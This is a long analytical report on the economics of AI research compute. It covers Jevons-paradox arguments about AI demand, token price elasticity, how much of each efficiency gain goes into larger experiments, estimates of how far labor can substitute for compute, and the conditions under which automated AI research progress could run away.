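In Northeastern Global News' *What is Jevons Paradox?* (2025), three economists at Northeastern University disagreed about whether Jevons's argument applied to AI. Richeng Piao accepted the analogy and expected cheaper AI to attract startups, schools and small businesses, which would raise chip sales. Philip Hanser thought it was too early to tell. He said greater use would cancel some of DeepSeek's saving, but he didn't know whether it would cancel all of it. He guessed that the whole saving would disappear if AI replaced people's work, and that some of it might survive if AI only assisted them.

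Hanser also pointed out that DeepSeek had reported its savings in training, whereas customers create demand by using a finished model. This is a good objection to a simple comparison with coal, because a better steam engine lowered the cost of every hour of work. Training is a one-time cost, so cutting it doesn't by itself make each answer cheaper to produce. It can still lower prices by letting more competitors into the market. V3's design also made answers cheaper directly, because the model uses only 37 billion of its parameters when it responds.

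Madhavi Venkatesan raised the more basic objection that people who cited Jevons to predict more demand for AI showed little of his concern about exhausting a limited resource. She also noted that DeepSeek developed its methods under American restrictions on chip sales, unlike an ironmaster who could buy as much coal as he could afford.

### Services, training runs and experiments

Much of the dispute was confused because "demand for compute" can mean several things. Nadella was writing about demand for AI services, and Amodei was writing about spending on training. Neither addressed demand for compute to run experiments, which bears directly on the bottleneck in automated research. DeepSeek's published cost gave no information about that demand because it excluded experiments.

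These kinds of demand can move in opposite directions. For example, suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips and uses half to serve customers and half for research and development, roughly OpenAI's split in 2025. A new method then doubles the number of answers each chip can serve. If customers ask for 1.5 times as many answers, serving them takes 37,500 chips, and the laboratory can move 12,500 to research, which gives research 25% more chips. If customers ask for three times as many, serving them takes 75,000 chips, and research loses half of its chips.

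In the second case, a Jevons effect in services worsens the shortage of research compute because customers compete with researchers for chips, at least until the laboratory uses the additional revenue to buy more. A larger final training run can also take chips away from experiments while it lasts.

### Token prices and spending in 2026

By late 2026 there was much better evidence on demand for AI services than Nadella or his critics had. OpenRouter sells developers access to many companies' models and tracks their token use and spending. Paid token use on the platform grew 44-fold between the weeks of January 5 and November 16, 2026, while the average price per token fell by 83%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). Spending therefore rose 7.6-fold.

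Ramp (2026) reports a similar rise among its business customers, whose monthly spending on AI quadrupled between February 2025 and February 2026. According to figures in the Star-Telegram, token use grew elevenfold and spending sixfold between January 2025 and April 2026.

Prices fell partly because of real savings in computation. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%. The company credited the cut to another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had found calculations that the chips could do in advance, skip or run in parallel (Willison 2026). But average prices also fall when buyers switch to cheaper models, even if no model has become more efficient.

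OpenRouter measures price elasticity as the percentage growth in token use for each 1% fall in price. When it is above 1, spending rises as prices fall. It was 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to November 16.

If a measure like this simply compares growth in use with the fall in price, it also counts growth that comes from better models and new customers as an effect of lower prices. Suppose token use would have doubled at constant prices, but prices halved, and the true elasticity is 0.8. Token use then rises about 3.5-fold. Comparing the logarithmic changes in use and price gives an apparent elasticity of 1.8, although the price cut by itself reduced spending by 13%. The drop from 5.5 to 1.2 could therefore mean that adoption slowed, even if buyers were as sensitive to prices as before.

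Temporary discounts make it easier to isolate the effect of price. OpenAI discounted two of its models, Terra and Luna, from July 27 to August 14. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily token use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only 1.1-fold for Sol, which stayed at its list price. Most of the discounted models' gain in market share came from other laboratories. Customers who switch suppliers raise OpenAI's sales without necessarily increasing the industry's use of chips, so demand responds more to one company's discount than it would to a price cut across the market.

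*Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) cites economists who used OpenRouter and Microsoft cloud data to estimate the short-run elasticity. They found it was just above 1, so any short-run Jevons effect would be small. Dubach explains this with the example of a bank that has approved $2 million for using AI to review contracts. If tokens become ten times cheaper, the bank can review ten times as many contracts, but its managers have no obvious reason to ask for a bigger budget. Demand could respond more over a longer period if developers switch to designs that use more tokens per task, as in Zhang and Zhang's model.

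### Signs of a slowdown in autumn 2026

In September, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that the average price businesses paid per million tokens had fallen 41% since March, from $1.15 to $0.68. Token use was still growing, but Ramp warned that it might not grow fast enough to make up for lower prices. Among the 1% of firms that spend the most on AI, the typical monthly bill per employee fell 9.7% in August, to $7,205. These firms account for about 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses, according to Fortune (2026), so a lasting decline would hurt both labs.

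One month's figures for such a small group are weak evidence. Ramp had just raised its July estimate from about $7,400 to about $8,000 as more payments came in, and without that revision the August drop would have looked much smaller. Many engineers also take time off in August.

OpenRouter's figures for the autumn support the same conclusion. In the four weeks to mid-November, developers used 39% more tokens than in the four weeks before, but their spending did not grow. Flat spending fits an elasticity of demand of about 1, which is close to OpenRouter's latest figure. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, also described spending as flatlining, but wrote that the elasticity was falling ever closer to zero. If it were near zero, spending would have fallen almost as fast as prices.

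Other evidence suggests that demand was still growing. Kharazian (2026) found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that spending by Ramp's customers reached a new peak in October, though it was only 1.65% higher than in September. The top 1% of firms also increased their spending that month.

Data from card payments and OpenRouter miss a large part of the market. In *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, Tunguz (2026) notes that corporate cards don't capture direct contracts or purchases through cloud marketplaces, where Anthropic gets nearly half of its revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew 13.6-fold, to $16.3 billion, in the first half of 2026. After its Opus 4.5 model lowered the cost per task in November 2025, quarterly sales growth rose from 48% to 132%. These figures suggest a strong response to cheaper AI, but Opus 4.5 was also a better model than its predecessor,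 and first-half results can't rule out a slowdown in the autumn.

Prices didn't fall equally for everyone either. YipitData, whose data include large companies that buy AI through cloud services, found that token prices fell by only 6% over the first five months of 2026. Tunguz, an investor, calculates an elasticity of 4.3 from Ramp's data, using an 11.1-fold rise in tokens and a 43% fall in price. Those two figures imply a 6.3-fold rise in spending, but he reports a 4.7-fold rise, so the estimate is only rough.

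### From tokens to research compute

None of these series measures chip use. A token from a small model takes much less computation than one from a large model, and businesses increasingly use a mix of both. Dubach reports that models with freely downloadable parameters handle 19% of companies' tokens but receive 4% of their spending. He adds that the price of a fixed level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running the best models on standard tests rises three- to eighteenfold, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. A 44-fold increase in tokens could therefore correspond to a much smaller increase in computation.

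Chip rents indicate demand more directly. Tunguz reports that rents at cloud companies that specialize in AI chips rose by 48% over the year to November 2026. Supply was growing at the same time, so demand must have grown faster. This counts against the prediction that more efficient methods would soon leave the industry with more chips than it needed. The rise in rents doesn't show that the methods caused the growth in demand, or how much of that growth came from research.

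A slowdown in customers' spending would also have mixed effects on research. Laboratories would have less revenue with which to buy chips, but they would need fewer chips for serving customers, and lower rents would make experiments cheaper. A surge in spending would have the opposite effects. Customers' response to cheaper tokens is also weak evidence about η, the extra research that a laboratory buys when progress gets cheaper, because a bank with a fixed budget for reviewing contracts and a laboratory racing to build a better model could react very differently to the same fall in cost.

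The laboratories' own research budgets, which a later section examines, are more relevant to whether compute-saving methods ease the bottleneck in automated AI research. But even if a laboratory puts all the compute it saves back into research, new experiments may use it up and leave the bottleneck in place.

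## Whether savings buy more experiments or larger ones

A laboratory can use saved compute to run more experiments of the kind it already runs, or to run larger ones. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's 2025 analysis of the compute bottleneck that it can run more. He treats the number of experiments, rather than compute itself, as the scarce input. If a laboratory's methods become twice as efficient, it can train a model of a given capability with half the compute, so the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level of capability.

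If Davidson is right, the number of experiments replaces K in the CES formula, and every improvement in methods raises the ceiling.

### The near-frontier objection

Davidson also gives a skeptic's likely reply, that more experiments at the old level of capability may teach a laboratory little about the model it wants to train next. On this view, progress depends on near-frontier experiments, which are a sizeable fraction of the size of the largest current training run. When methods improve, the laboratory trains a more capable model, and its experiments have to be near that model's level of capability.

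Whitfill and Wu express this idea as a measure of how many near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run:

E = x · K_res / K_tra

K_res is research compute, and K_tra is the compute used to train frontier models. The ratio K_res/K_tra is the number of full-size frontier training runs that could be done with the research compute. The factor x, which is at least 1, is the gain from extrapolating from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth the size of the frontier run accurately predicts the full-size result, x is 1,000. A laboratory with equal amounts of research and training compute can then run 1,000 informative experiments instead of one.

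Efficiency doesn't appear in the formula because it cancels out. If a new method makes every unit of computation do A times as much, effective research compute becomes A·K_res and the effective size of the frontier run becomes A·K_tra:

(A · K_res) / (A · K_tra) = K_res / K_tra

The laboratory's experiments and the model they are meant to inform improve by the same factor. To raise E, the laboratory has to add research chips, shrink its frontier run or learn to extrapolate from smaller runs.

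This cancellation assumes that the laboratory spends as much computation on its frontier run as before and uses the whole gain to train a better model. It could instead use less computation to train a model only as capable as before, which would lower K_tra and raise E. A laboratory with close competitors would probably not do this for long, but one that wanted to speed up its research might do it for a while.

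### An example with 100 units of compute

Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of research compute and its frontier run takes 10, which is close to OpenAI's proportion in 2024. If only full-size experiments are informative (x = 1), the laboratory can run ten of them. Now suppose its methods become twice as efficient.

| Size of experiment after the gain | Compute per run | Number of runs | Equivalent compute per run with the old methods |
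|---|---|---|---|
| Same capability as before | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Same raw size as before | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Frontier run doubles in raw size, and experiments follow | 20 | 5 | 40 |

The first row shows Davidson's case, and the second shows the near-frontier objection. In the third row, the laboratory responds to the better method by making its frontier run larger, as Amodei said laboratories do, and ends up with half as many near-frontier experiments as before.

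If runs at a hundredth of full size are informative, every run count in the table is a hundred times larger, but the second row still shows no increase. Learning from small experiments therefore relieves the compute bottleneck only if those experiments also become smaller relative to the frontier run as methods improve.

### The absorption share

The first two rows are extremes, and real research may fall between them. Let S be the effective size an experiment needs in order to be informative, measured by the computation the old methods would have taken. Suppose this size grows with efficiency:

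S = S₀ · A^β

S₀ is the required size before the gain, when A = 1. The exponent β is the absorption share, the fraction of an efficiency gain (in logarithms) that larger experiments take up. Each unit of compute now does A times as much, so an experiment costs S₀ · A^(β−1) units. A laboratory with K units of research compute can run

N = (K / S₀) · A^(1−β)

experiments. When β is 0, the number of experiments grows in step with efficiency, which is full relief. When β is 1, it doesn't grow at all, which is full absorption. With β at 0.5, doubling efficiency lets the laboratory in the example run about 14 experiments instead of 10.

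The third row of the table corresponds to a β of 2 only if the better method led the laboratory to double its frontier run. New funding or cheaper chips could have led it to do so instead, which makes β hard to measure.

If the frontier run keeps its raw size, x stays constant when the absorption share β is 1 and doubles with each doubling of efficiency when β is 0. The 20 runs in the first row are half the size of the new frontier run, so they are all informative only if researchers have learned to extrapolate from half-size experiments. The main question is therefore whether researchers keep learning from experiments that are smaller and smaller fractions of the frontier run. The answer also affects whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips.

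### A decade of scarcer large experiments

Davidson thinks researchers may well be able to extrapolate in this way. He also argues that if near-frontier experiments were a serious bottleneck, algorithms should have improved more slowly over the past ten years. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute in that time, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it once could.

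*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that the computation used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. If both rates hold, the number of frontier-size runs that the world's chips could perform falls by roughly 18 to 34% a year.

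This is good evidence against the strictest form of the objection, in which progress is proportional to the number of near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence against a partial bottleneck, because labor grew at the same time. Total staff at the leading laboratories grew about two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. In Cotra's model, which weights the two inputs equally, doubling labor would more than make up for running a third fewer experiments. Progress could therefore stay steady even if experiments are quite important.

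One laboratory's supply of compute can also grow at a different rate from the world's total. OpenAI's stock of chips grew more than fourfold in a single year, about as fast as training runs have typically grown, so OpenAI may have kept its number of near-frontier experiments roughly constant. Whitfill and Wu's data can't show whether it did, because they had one press report on how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024 and assumed that the ratio of research to training compute, K_res/K_tra, was the same for four laboratories in every year from 2014.

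### Gains that grow with scale

A more direct test is whether small experiments could have revealed the improvements that turned out to matter. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) studied how the value of past improvements depends on model size. It measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, or how many times more computation the old method needs to match the new one.

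They trained LSTM and transformer language models at a range of sizes. The LSTM was a leading design for language models until the transformer, which nearly all current language models use, appeared in 2017. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. For each design, the researchers fitted a curve relating computation to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

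Part of a language model's loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in computation reduced the avoidable part by about 19% for transformers and 14% for LSTMs, so the transformer's advantage keeps growing with scale.

At about 10^15 arithmetic operations, all the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested were together worth a factor of about 8. They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a frontier training budget in 2023. In the November 2026 version of the paper, the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at that scale is about 3,360-fold:

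| Improvement | Estimated gain at the 2023 frontier |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements worth about the same at every scale | 2.6-fold |

The first two rows, whose value depends on scale, account for 88% of the total gain in logarithms.

These results limit how much relief we can expect on Davidson's argument. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total efficiency gain might be only 20-fold at 10^16 operations. If so, a laboratory that kept its experiments at that size could run 20 times as many as in 2012 on the same chips, not 3,360 times as many. The number of extra experiments depends on the efficiency gain at the size being run, and estimates based on frontier models can greatly overstate it.

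They also weaken his appeal to history. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same design. Compared with LSTMs, these models appear to become about 63% more efficient each year without any new discovery. Part of the past decade's steady algorithmic progress may therefore come from a single 2017 discovery whose advantage grows with scale. If so, discovery could have slowed as near-frontier experiments became scarcer, and the slowdown would have had little effect on the usual statistics.

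The size of the total gain is very uncertain. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the largest transformer run took about 2 × 10^17 operations, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of roughly 65,000. Changing the gap between the two curves' slopes by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485-fold to about 35,900-fold, even when the curves stay fixed at a point within the measured range. LSTMs might also have done better with as many years of tuning as transformers have had. The study leaves out the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models, and it takes its estimates for better data and mixture-of-experts designs from other papers.

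Some of these omissions may make the effect of scale look smaller than it is. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts designs, which DeepSeek used in V3, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two papers that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, which kept growing with compute. It also describes evidence that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers works poorly or not at all in models below a certain size, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes.

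### A growing gain can still be visible early

Researchers can find such methods without near-frontier experiments. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, but it was already large in Gundlach and colleagues' smallest models. Their final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors of a type that Nvidia introduced in 2017. That was enough to show that the two curves had different slopes, but not precisely how far apart they would be at the frontier. To decide which ideas to test at the next size up, a laboratory may need to know only which method gains more from scale.

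The researchers did have the advantage of knowing which design had won. They also say that some methods might make small models worse but large ones better. Nobody knows how many such methods a laboratory misses by screening ideas on small models.

The second row of the table is closer to this problem. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most additional computation into larger models. In 2022, a team at DeepMind showed that the amount of training text should grow as quickly as model size, a result called the Chinchilla scaling law. According to a formula Gundlach and colleagues derive from the two recommendations, switching to the newer one saves about a fifth of the computation at 10^20 operations and nearly three quarters at the 2023 frontier, so a laboratory running only small experiments would have had little reason to switch.

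### How much computation past innovations took

Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimated how much computation researchers used to develop such methods. (He is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, not the Matthew Barnett who wrote about DeepSeek for Epoch AI.) He listed 36 innovations used in pretraining, the main stage of training on large amounts of text, for Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the computation used to train every model for the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware.

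The transformer was among the methods that took the least compute to develop. All the experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, on one machine with eight graphics processors. The Chinchilla scaling law took 1.05 × 10^23 operations, over two thousand times as much. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design took 1.19 × 10^23 and its multi-head latent attention took 1.56 × 10^23, while its method for balancing the load among experts took less than 3 × 10^21.

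Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, because they are faster ways of doing mathematically equivalent calculations. Researchers can check that the answer hasn't changed without training a whole model. Some of these methods do need a lot of hardware for a short time, since a technique for splitting work across thousands of chips has to be tested on many chips.

Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have developed with limited compute. About half required no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half could have been developed on hardware no faster than eight H100 chips. He concludes that such limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This supports Davidson, since about half of the methods behind two leading open models came from experiments that used far less compute than frontier training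 runs.

But the count gives every innovation equal weight. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, two innovations account for most of the gain, and the GPT-2 limit would have allowed the transformer but not the Chinchilla experiments. Losing half of the innovations could mean losing much more or much less than half of the progress.

The growth in these requirements is more informative about β. Among innovations that took a meaningful amount of computation, the total rose about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), while frontier training runs grew four- to fivefold a year. If experiments had to stay at a fixed fraction of the frontier run, and each innovation took about the same number of them, the two rates should have been equal. The slower growth suggests that researchers developed new methods with a shrinking fraction of the frontier run's computation, as Davidson predicts.

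The same number could also support the opposite conclusion if one attributes all growth in experiments to better methods. If efficiency improved threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and raw computation per innovation grew 2.5-fold, effective computation grew about 7.5-fold, which would imply a β of about 1.8. But budgets were also rising, and a dollar bought about 1.3 times as much computing performance each year. Barnett's totals also combine the size and number of experiments, and they measure what researchers used as compute became more plentiful, which may be well above what they needed.

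Other gaps in the data make the requirements look too low. Published papers rarely count the failed experiments behind them, and Barnett leaves out later work that confirmed a method on larger models. He also has no data on methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept secret. Seven of the 36 innovations came from academic groups, which could seldom afford near-frontier experiments even if such experiments would have been useful.

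### Whether results from small models carry over

Since these studies, researchers have looked more closely at when small experiments are reliable. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) reviews successes and failures. In one success, a team accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. That corresponds to an x of about 1,000, but the team was predicting how well a fixed training recipe would do with more computation, which is a fairly easy question. Predictions fail more often when the recipe itself changes, for example when researchers use a different mix of data, and most research experiments test changes of this kind.

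Poor tuning explains some of the failures. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters and varied their hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations at each size, they found no reliable relationship between size and performance. With 64 combinations the relationship became visible, and with 256 they could estimate it accurately. Small models are harder to tune, as only 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

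This is encouraging for automated research, because trying hundreds of settings takes more patience than computing power. A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one GPU, so at $2 an hour, training 256 such models costs at most about $500. Lourie and colleagues used their approach to study where in a transformer to place the layers that keep its internal numbers in a stable range, a question that had taken the field years to settle. Their results from small models favored the same answer the field had reached.

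The largest model in these tests was still thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, and small errors in the fitted curves grew when the researchers extrapolated. They therefore recommend using small runs to understand how a change behaves as models grow, but are more cautious about using them to predict exact results. They also expect research on data to need different techniques.

Small runs can also help researchers choose training data, if they adjust the runs. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports more than 20,000 training runs that tested whether small models rank training datasets in the same order as large ones. With standard learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With much lower learning rates for the small models, it rose above 0.92. This change made small experiments considerably more informative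 without using more compute, which amounts to an increase in x.

Researchers sometimes need a larger model to discover a problem. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that starting training from smaller random parameters lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. It traced the difference to two features of the architecture, and correcting both restored the benefit. A laboratory would have expected too much from the method if it had tested only the small model, and would probably have rejected it after testing only the larger one.

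### Why confirmation runs could raise β over time

Small runs alone can't show whether their results will hold for large models. König and colleagues conclude that researchers have to check this with additional, larger experiments. A laboratory may therefore do most of its searching with small models and still need some near-frontier runs to confirm what it finds.

An invented example shows how this affects the absorption share. Suppose each improvement takes 40 screening experiments of 1 unit each and one confirmation run of 10 units. Screening experiments can stay at the same level of capability, so they need less compute as methods improve. Confirmation runs must match the frontier run, which stays at 10 units.

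| Efficiency | Compute per improvement | Improvements from 100 units | Share of compute spent on confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2.0 | 20% |
| 2 | 30 | 3.3 | 33% |
| 10 | 14 | 7.1 | 71% |
| 100 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 96% |

In this example, β for the next small gain in efficiency equals the share of compute that goes to confirmation runs. The first doubling of efficiency lets the laboratory make two thirds more improvements with the same chips. But as screening uses less compute, confirmation takes up a larger share, and the laboratory can never make more than ten improvements with 100 units. A low β today would therefore not guarantee a low β after several more years of progress.

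The laboratory could delay this by testing several improvements in one confirmation run or by confirming them on smaller models. It could also look for different methods. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories may have developed algorithms that favor large runs because they expected to keep scaling up. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, which could lower β.

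A laboratory could estimate its β by tracking how the size of its informative experiments changes as its methods improve. Outsiders can't do this because laboratories don't publish how they divide research compute among experiments of different sizes. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger training runs increase the need for experimental compute, and they ask laboratories to release detailed figures on the compute their experiments use.

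## How reinvestment changes the substitutability of labor for compute

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well extra labor can make up for missing experiments in a research process when the methods and the size of an informative experiment stay the same. Economists who study laboratories seldom observe σ directly, because over a few years a laboratory also improves its algorithms, resizes its experiments and trains larger models. They measure something closer to the effective elasticity, which is how well labor substitutes for raw compute after these adjustments.

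The effective elasticity can differ greatly from σ. Suppose each experiment needs one researcher and ten chips, so σ is zero, and a laboratory has ten researchers and 100 chips. If AI agents find a method that lets an experiment run on five chips, the laboratory can put ten more researchers to work on the same 100 chips. Someone who counted only chips and researchers would conclude that labor had partly replaced compute, although no experiment can use a second researcher. If informative experiments then came to need ten chips again, there would be no chips for the extra researchers' experiments, and the effective elasticity would also be zero.

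### An estimate from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each laboratory chooses the cheapest mix of labor and compute for the research it wants to do, which implies

ln(K_res/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

Here K_res is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and p is the price of compute. The estimate of σ is the slope of this line, and the constant can differ between laboratories.

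Whitfill and Wu had to guess at much of their data. They took wages from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where these existed, and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. Their headcounts include staff who do no research. They priced compute at the rental rate of the chips each laboratory was probably using. They had no data on research compute over time, so they set it at a third of each laboratory's estimated training compute, the ratio given in a press report on OpenAI's 2024 spending.

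With these data σ comes out at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labor and compute look like strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, which adds the compute used for frontier training, K_tra, to the equation:

ln(K_res/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + (1−σ) · ln K_tra + constant

The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, a σ of zero means that extra labor achieves nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

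### Why one variable reverses the result

An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Wages stay constant, the price of compute halves and the frontier run grows tenfold. Meanwhile, a laboratory expands its research compute tenfold and doubles its staff. Compute per employee has grown fivefold in response to a twofold change in relative prices, so σ is ln 5/ln 2, or about 2.3.

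The laboratory runs as many near-frontier experiments as before, but each one costs five times as much because it takes ten times the compute at half the price. Experiments per employee have halved while their relative price has risen fivefold, so σ measured in experiments is ln 2/ln 5, or about 0.43. In both versions the laboratory spends a growing share of its budget on compute. This suggests substitution when the input is measured as compute, whose price fell, but complementarity when it is measured as experiments, whose price rose.

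The assumed ratio of research to training compute weakens the second estimate further. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and Whitfill and Wu warn that their estimate could be "badly wrong" for this reason. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation. Replacing K_res with K_tra/3 and simplifying leaves

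−ln H = σ · ln(w/p) − σ · ln K_tra + constant

Headcount is the laboratory's only remaining choice in this equation, so a σ near zero means that headcount barely responded to relative prices once training compute is taken into account. That could be because labor and experiments are used in fixed proportions, or because young companies were hiring as fast as they could.

Whitfill and Wu give one argument for preferring the second model, which is that adding training compute should not have changed σ if the first model were right. But because research compute is defined as a multiple of training compute, adding training compute would distort the estimate of σ even if the first model were right. This definition also helps explain why the second equation accounts for 98% of the variation in the data.

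The assumed ratio of research compute to final training compute affects the first estimate less. OpenAI's ratio was probably about nine in 2024, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, but an error of the same factor every year changes only the constant. But 2.58 is too low if research compute grew faster than training compute as chips got cheaper, and too high if it grew more slowly.

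### How stable the estimates are

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different data and methods.

| Variation | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in labor cost | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different price of compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

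The right-hand column stays near zero or below it, as expected if the assumed ratio drives the result. The left-hand column is less stable. From 2020 onward the standard error is 0.67, so the data can't rule out a σ of 1 or less.

The last row matters most for compute-saving methods. It treats better algorithms as a further fall in the price of compute, with efficiency doubling every eight months, which changes the estimated relationship between labor and compute from substitutes to weak complements. But the calculation adjusts only the price, and a method that makes each chip twice as productive also doubles the effective compute per employee. Adjusting both raises σ to roughly 1.5. This correction is new, and it is approximate because it treats prices and efficiency as steady trends.

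The assumption that laboratories choose the cheapest mix may also be wrong. One critic guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would speed up its progress 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would speed it up only 1.18-fold. A laboratory with those returns should spend about two and a half times as much on researchers as on research compute. OpenAI reportedly spent less on salaries in 2024 ($700 million) than on research compute ($1 billion). Laboratories may want more good researchers than they can hire quickly, in which case their spending doesn't show how useful each input is.

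Automation also reverses the change in relative prices. In these data, compute became cheap relative to labor and laboratories bought more of it per person, whereas AI agents make labor cheap relative to compute. The CES formula uses the same σ in both directions, but a laboratory that bought chips to train larger models has not shown that it could manage with fewer chips and more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, describe these findings as inconclusive.

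### When progress runs away

The value of σ matters so much because Whitfill and Wu put research effort into an equation for the growth of algorithm quality, A:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F^λ

F is research effort, which combines labor and compute through the CES formula, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects future progress. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, and constant research effort produces a falling percentage growth rate.

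Suppose AI can now do everything a human researcher does, and a laboratory's chips are fixed. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so labor grows in proportion to A. Progress runs away if the growth rate of A keeps rising. The condition for this depends on σ:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for runaway progress |
|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 |
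| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

In the middle row, γ is the weight of compute in research effort. When σ is above 1, research effort eventually grows as fast as labor, and this feedback can offset ideas getting harder to find. When σ is below 1, the fixed compute caps research effort, and an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

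The first condition holds the number of experiments fixed while algorithms improve, so it assumes full absorption. Critics of the paper objected that when software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run both twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers. If both inputs double, it no longer matters that they are complements, and the condition becomes φ + λ > 1 even when σ is below 1. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* similarly assumes that new ideas raise the productivity of both compute and labor.

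### Between full relief and full absorption

The absorption share, β, connects these two cases. The following derivation is this report's own. With raw research compute fixed, the number of informative experiments grows as A^(1−β), while AI labor grows as A. For any β above zero, experiments grow more slowly than labor and become the scarce input. When σ is below 1, research effort eventually grows only as fast as the scarce input, so F grows as A^(1−β). Putting this into the growth equation makes dA/dt proportional to A^(φ + (1−β)λ), and progress runs away if

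φ + (1−β)λ > 1

Economists often combine the two exponents into the returns to research effort, r = λ/(1−φ), which is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises for each 1% increase in research effort. With φ below 1, the condition becomes

β < 1 − 1/r

If r is 1.2, larger experiments can take up a sixth of each efficiency gain before the feedback becomes too weak. If r is 2, they can take up half. If r is 1 or less, the feedback is too weak even if larger experiments take up none of the gain.

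The table gives an example with σ = 0.5, φ = 0.5 and λ = 1, so r is 2. Labor, experiments, research effort and the growth rate all start at 1.

| β | Research effort at A = 100 | Research effort at A = 10,000 | Growth rate at A = 100 | Growth rate at A = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 198 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

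Only the last row has a ceiling on research effort. The ceiling in the CES formula is proportional to the number of experiments, and for any β below 1 that number keeps growing as methods improve. Research effort can therefore grow without limit even though σ is below 1. This growth may be very slow. With β at 0.9, efficiency has to rise a thousandfold to double the number of experiments. Progress in that row slows down even without a ceiling, because research effort doesn't grow fast enough to offset ideas getting harder to find. With β at 0.5, exactly at the threshold, the growth rate settles at twice its starting value.

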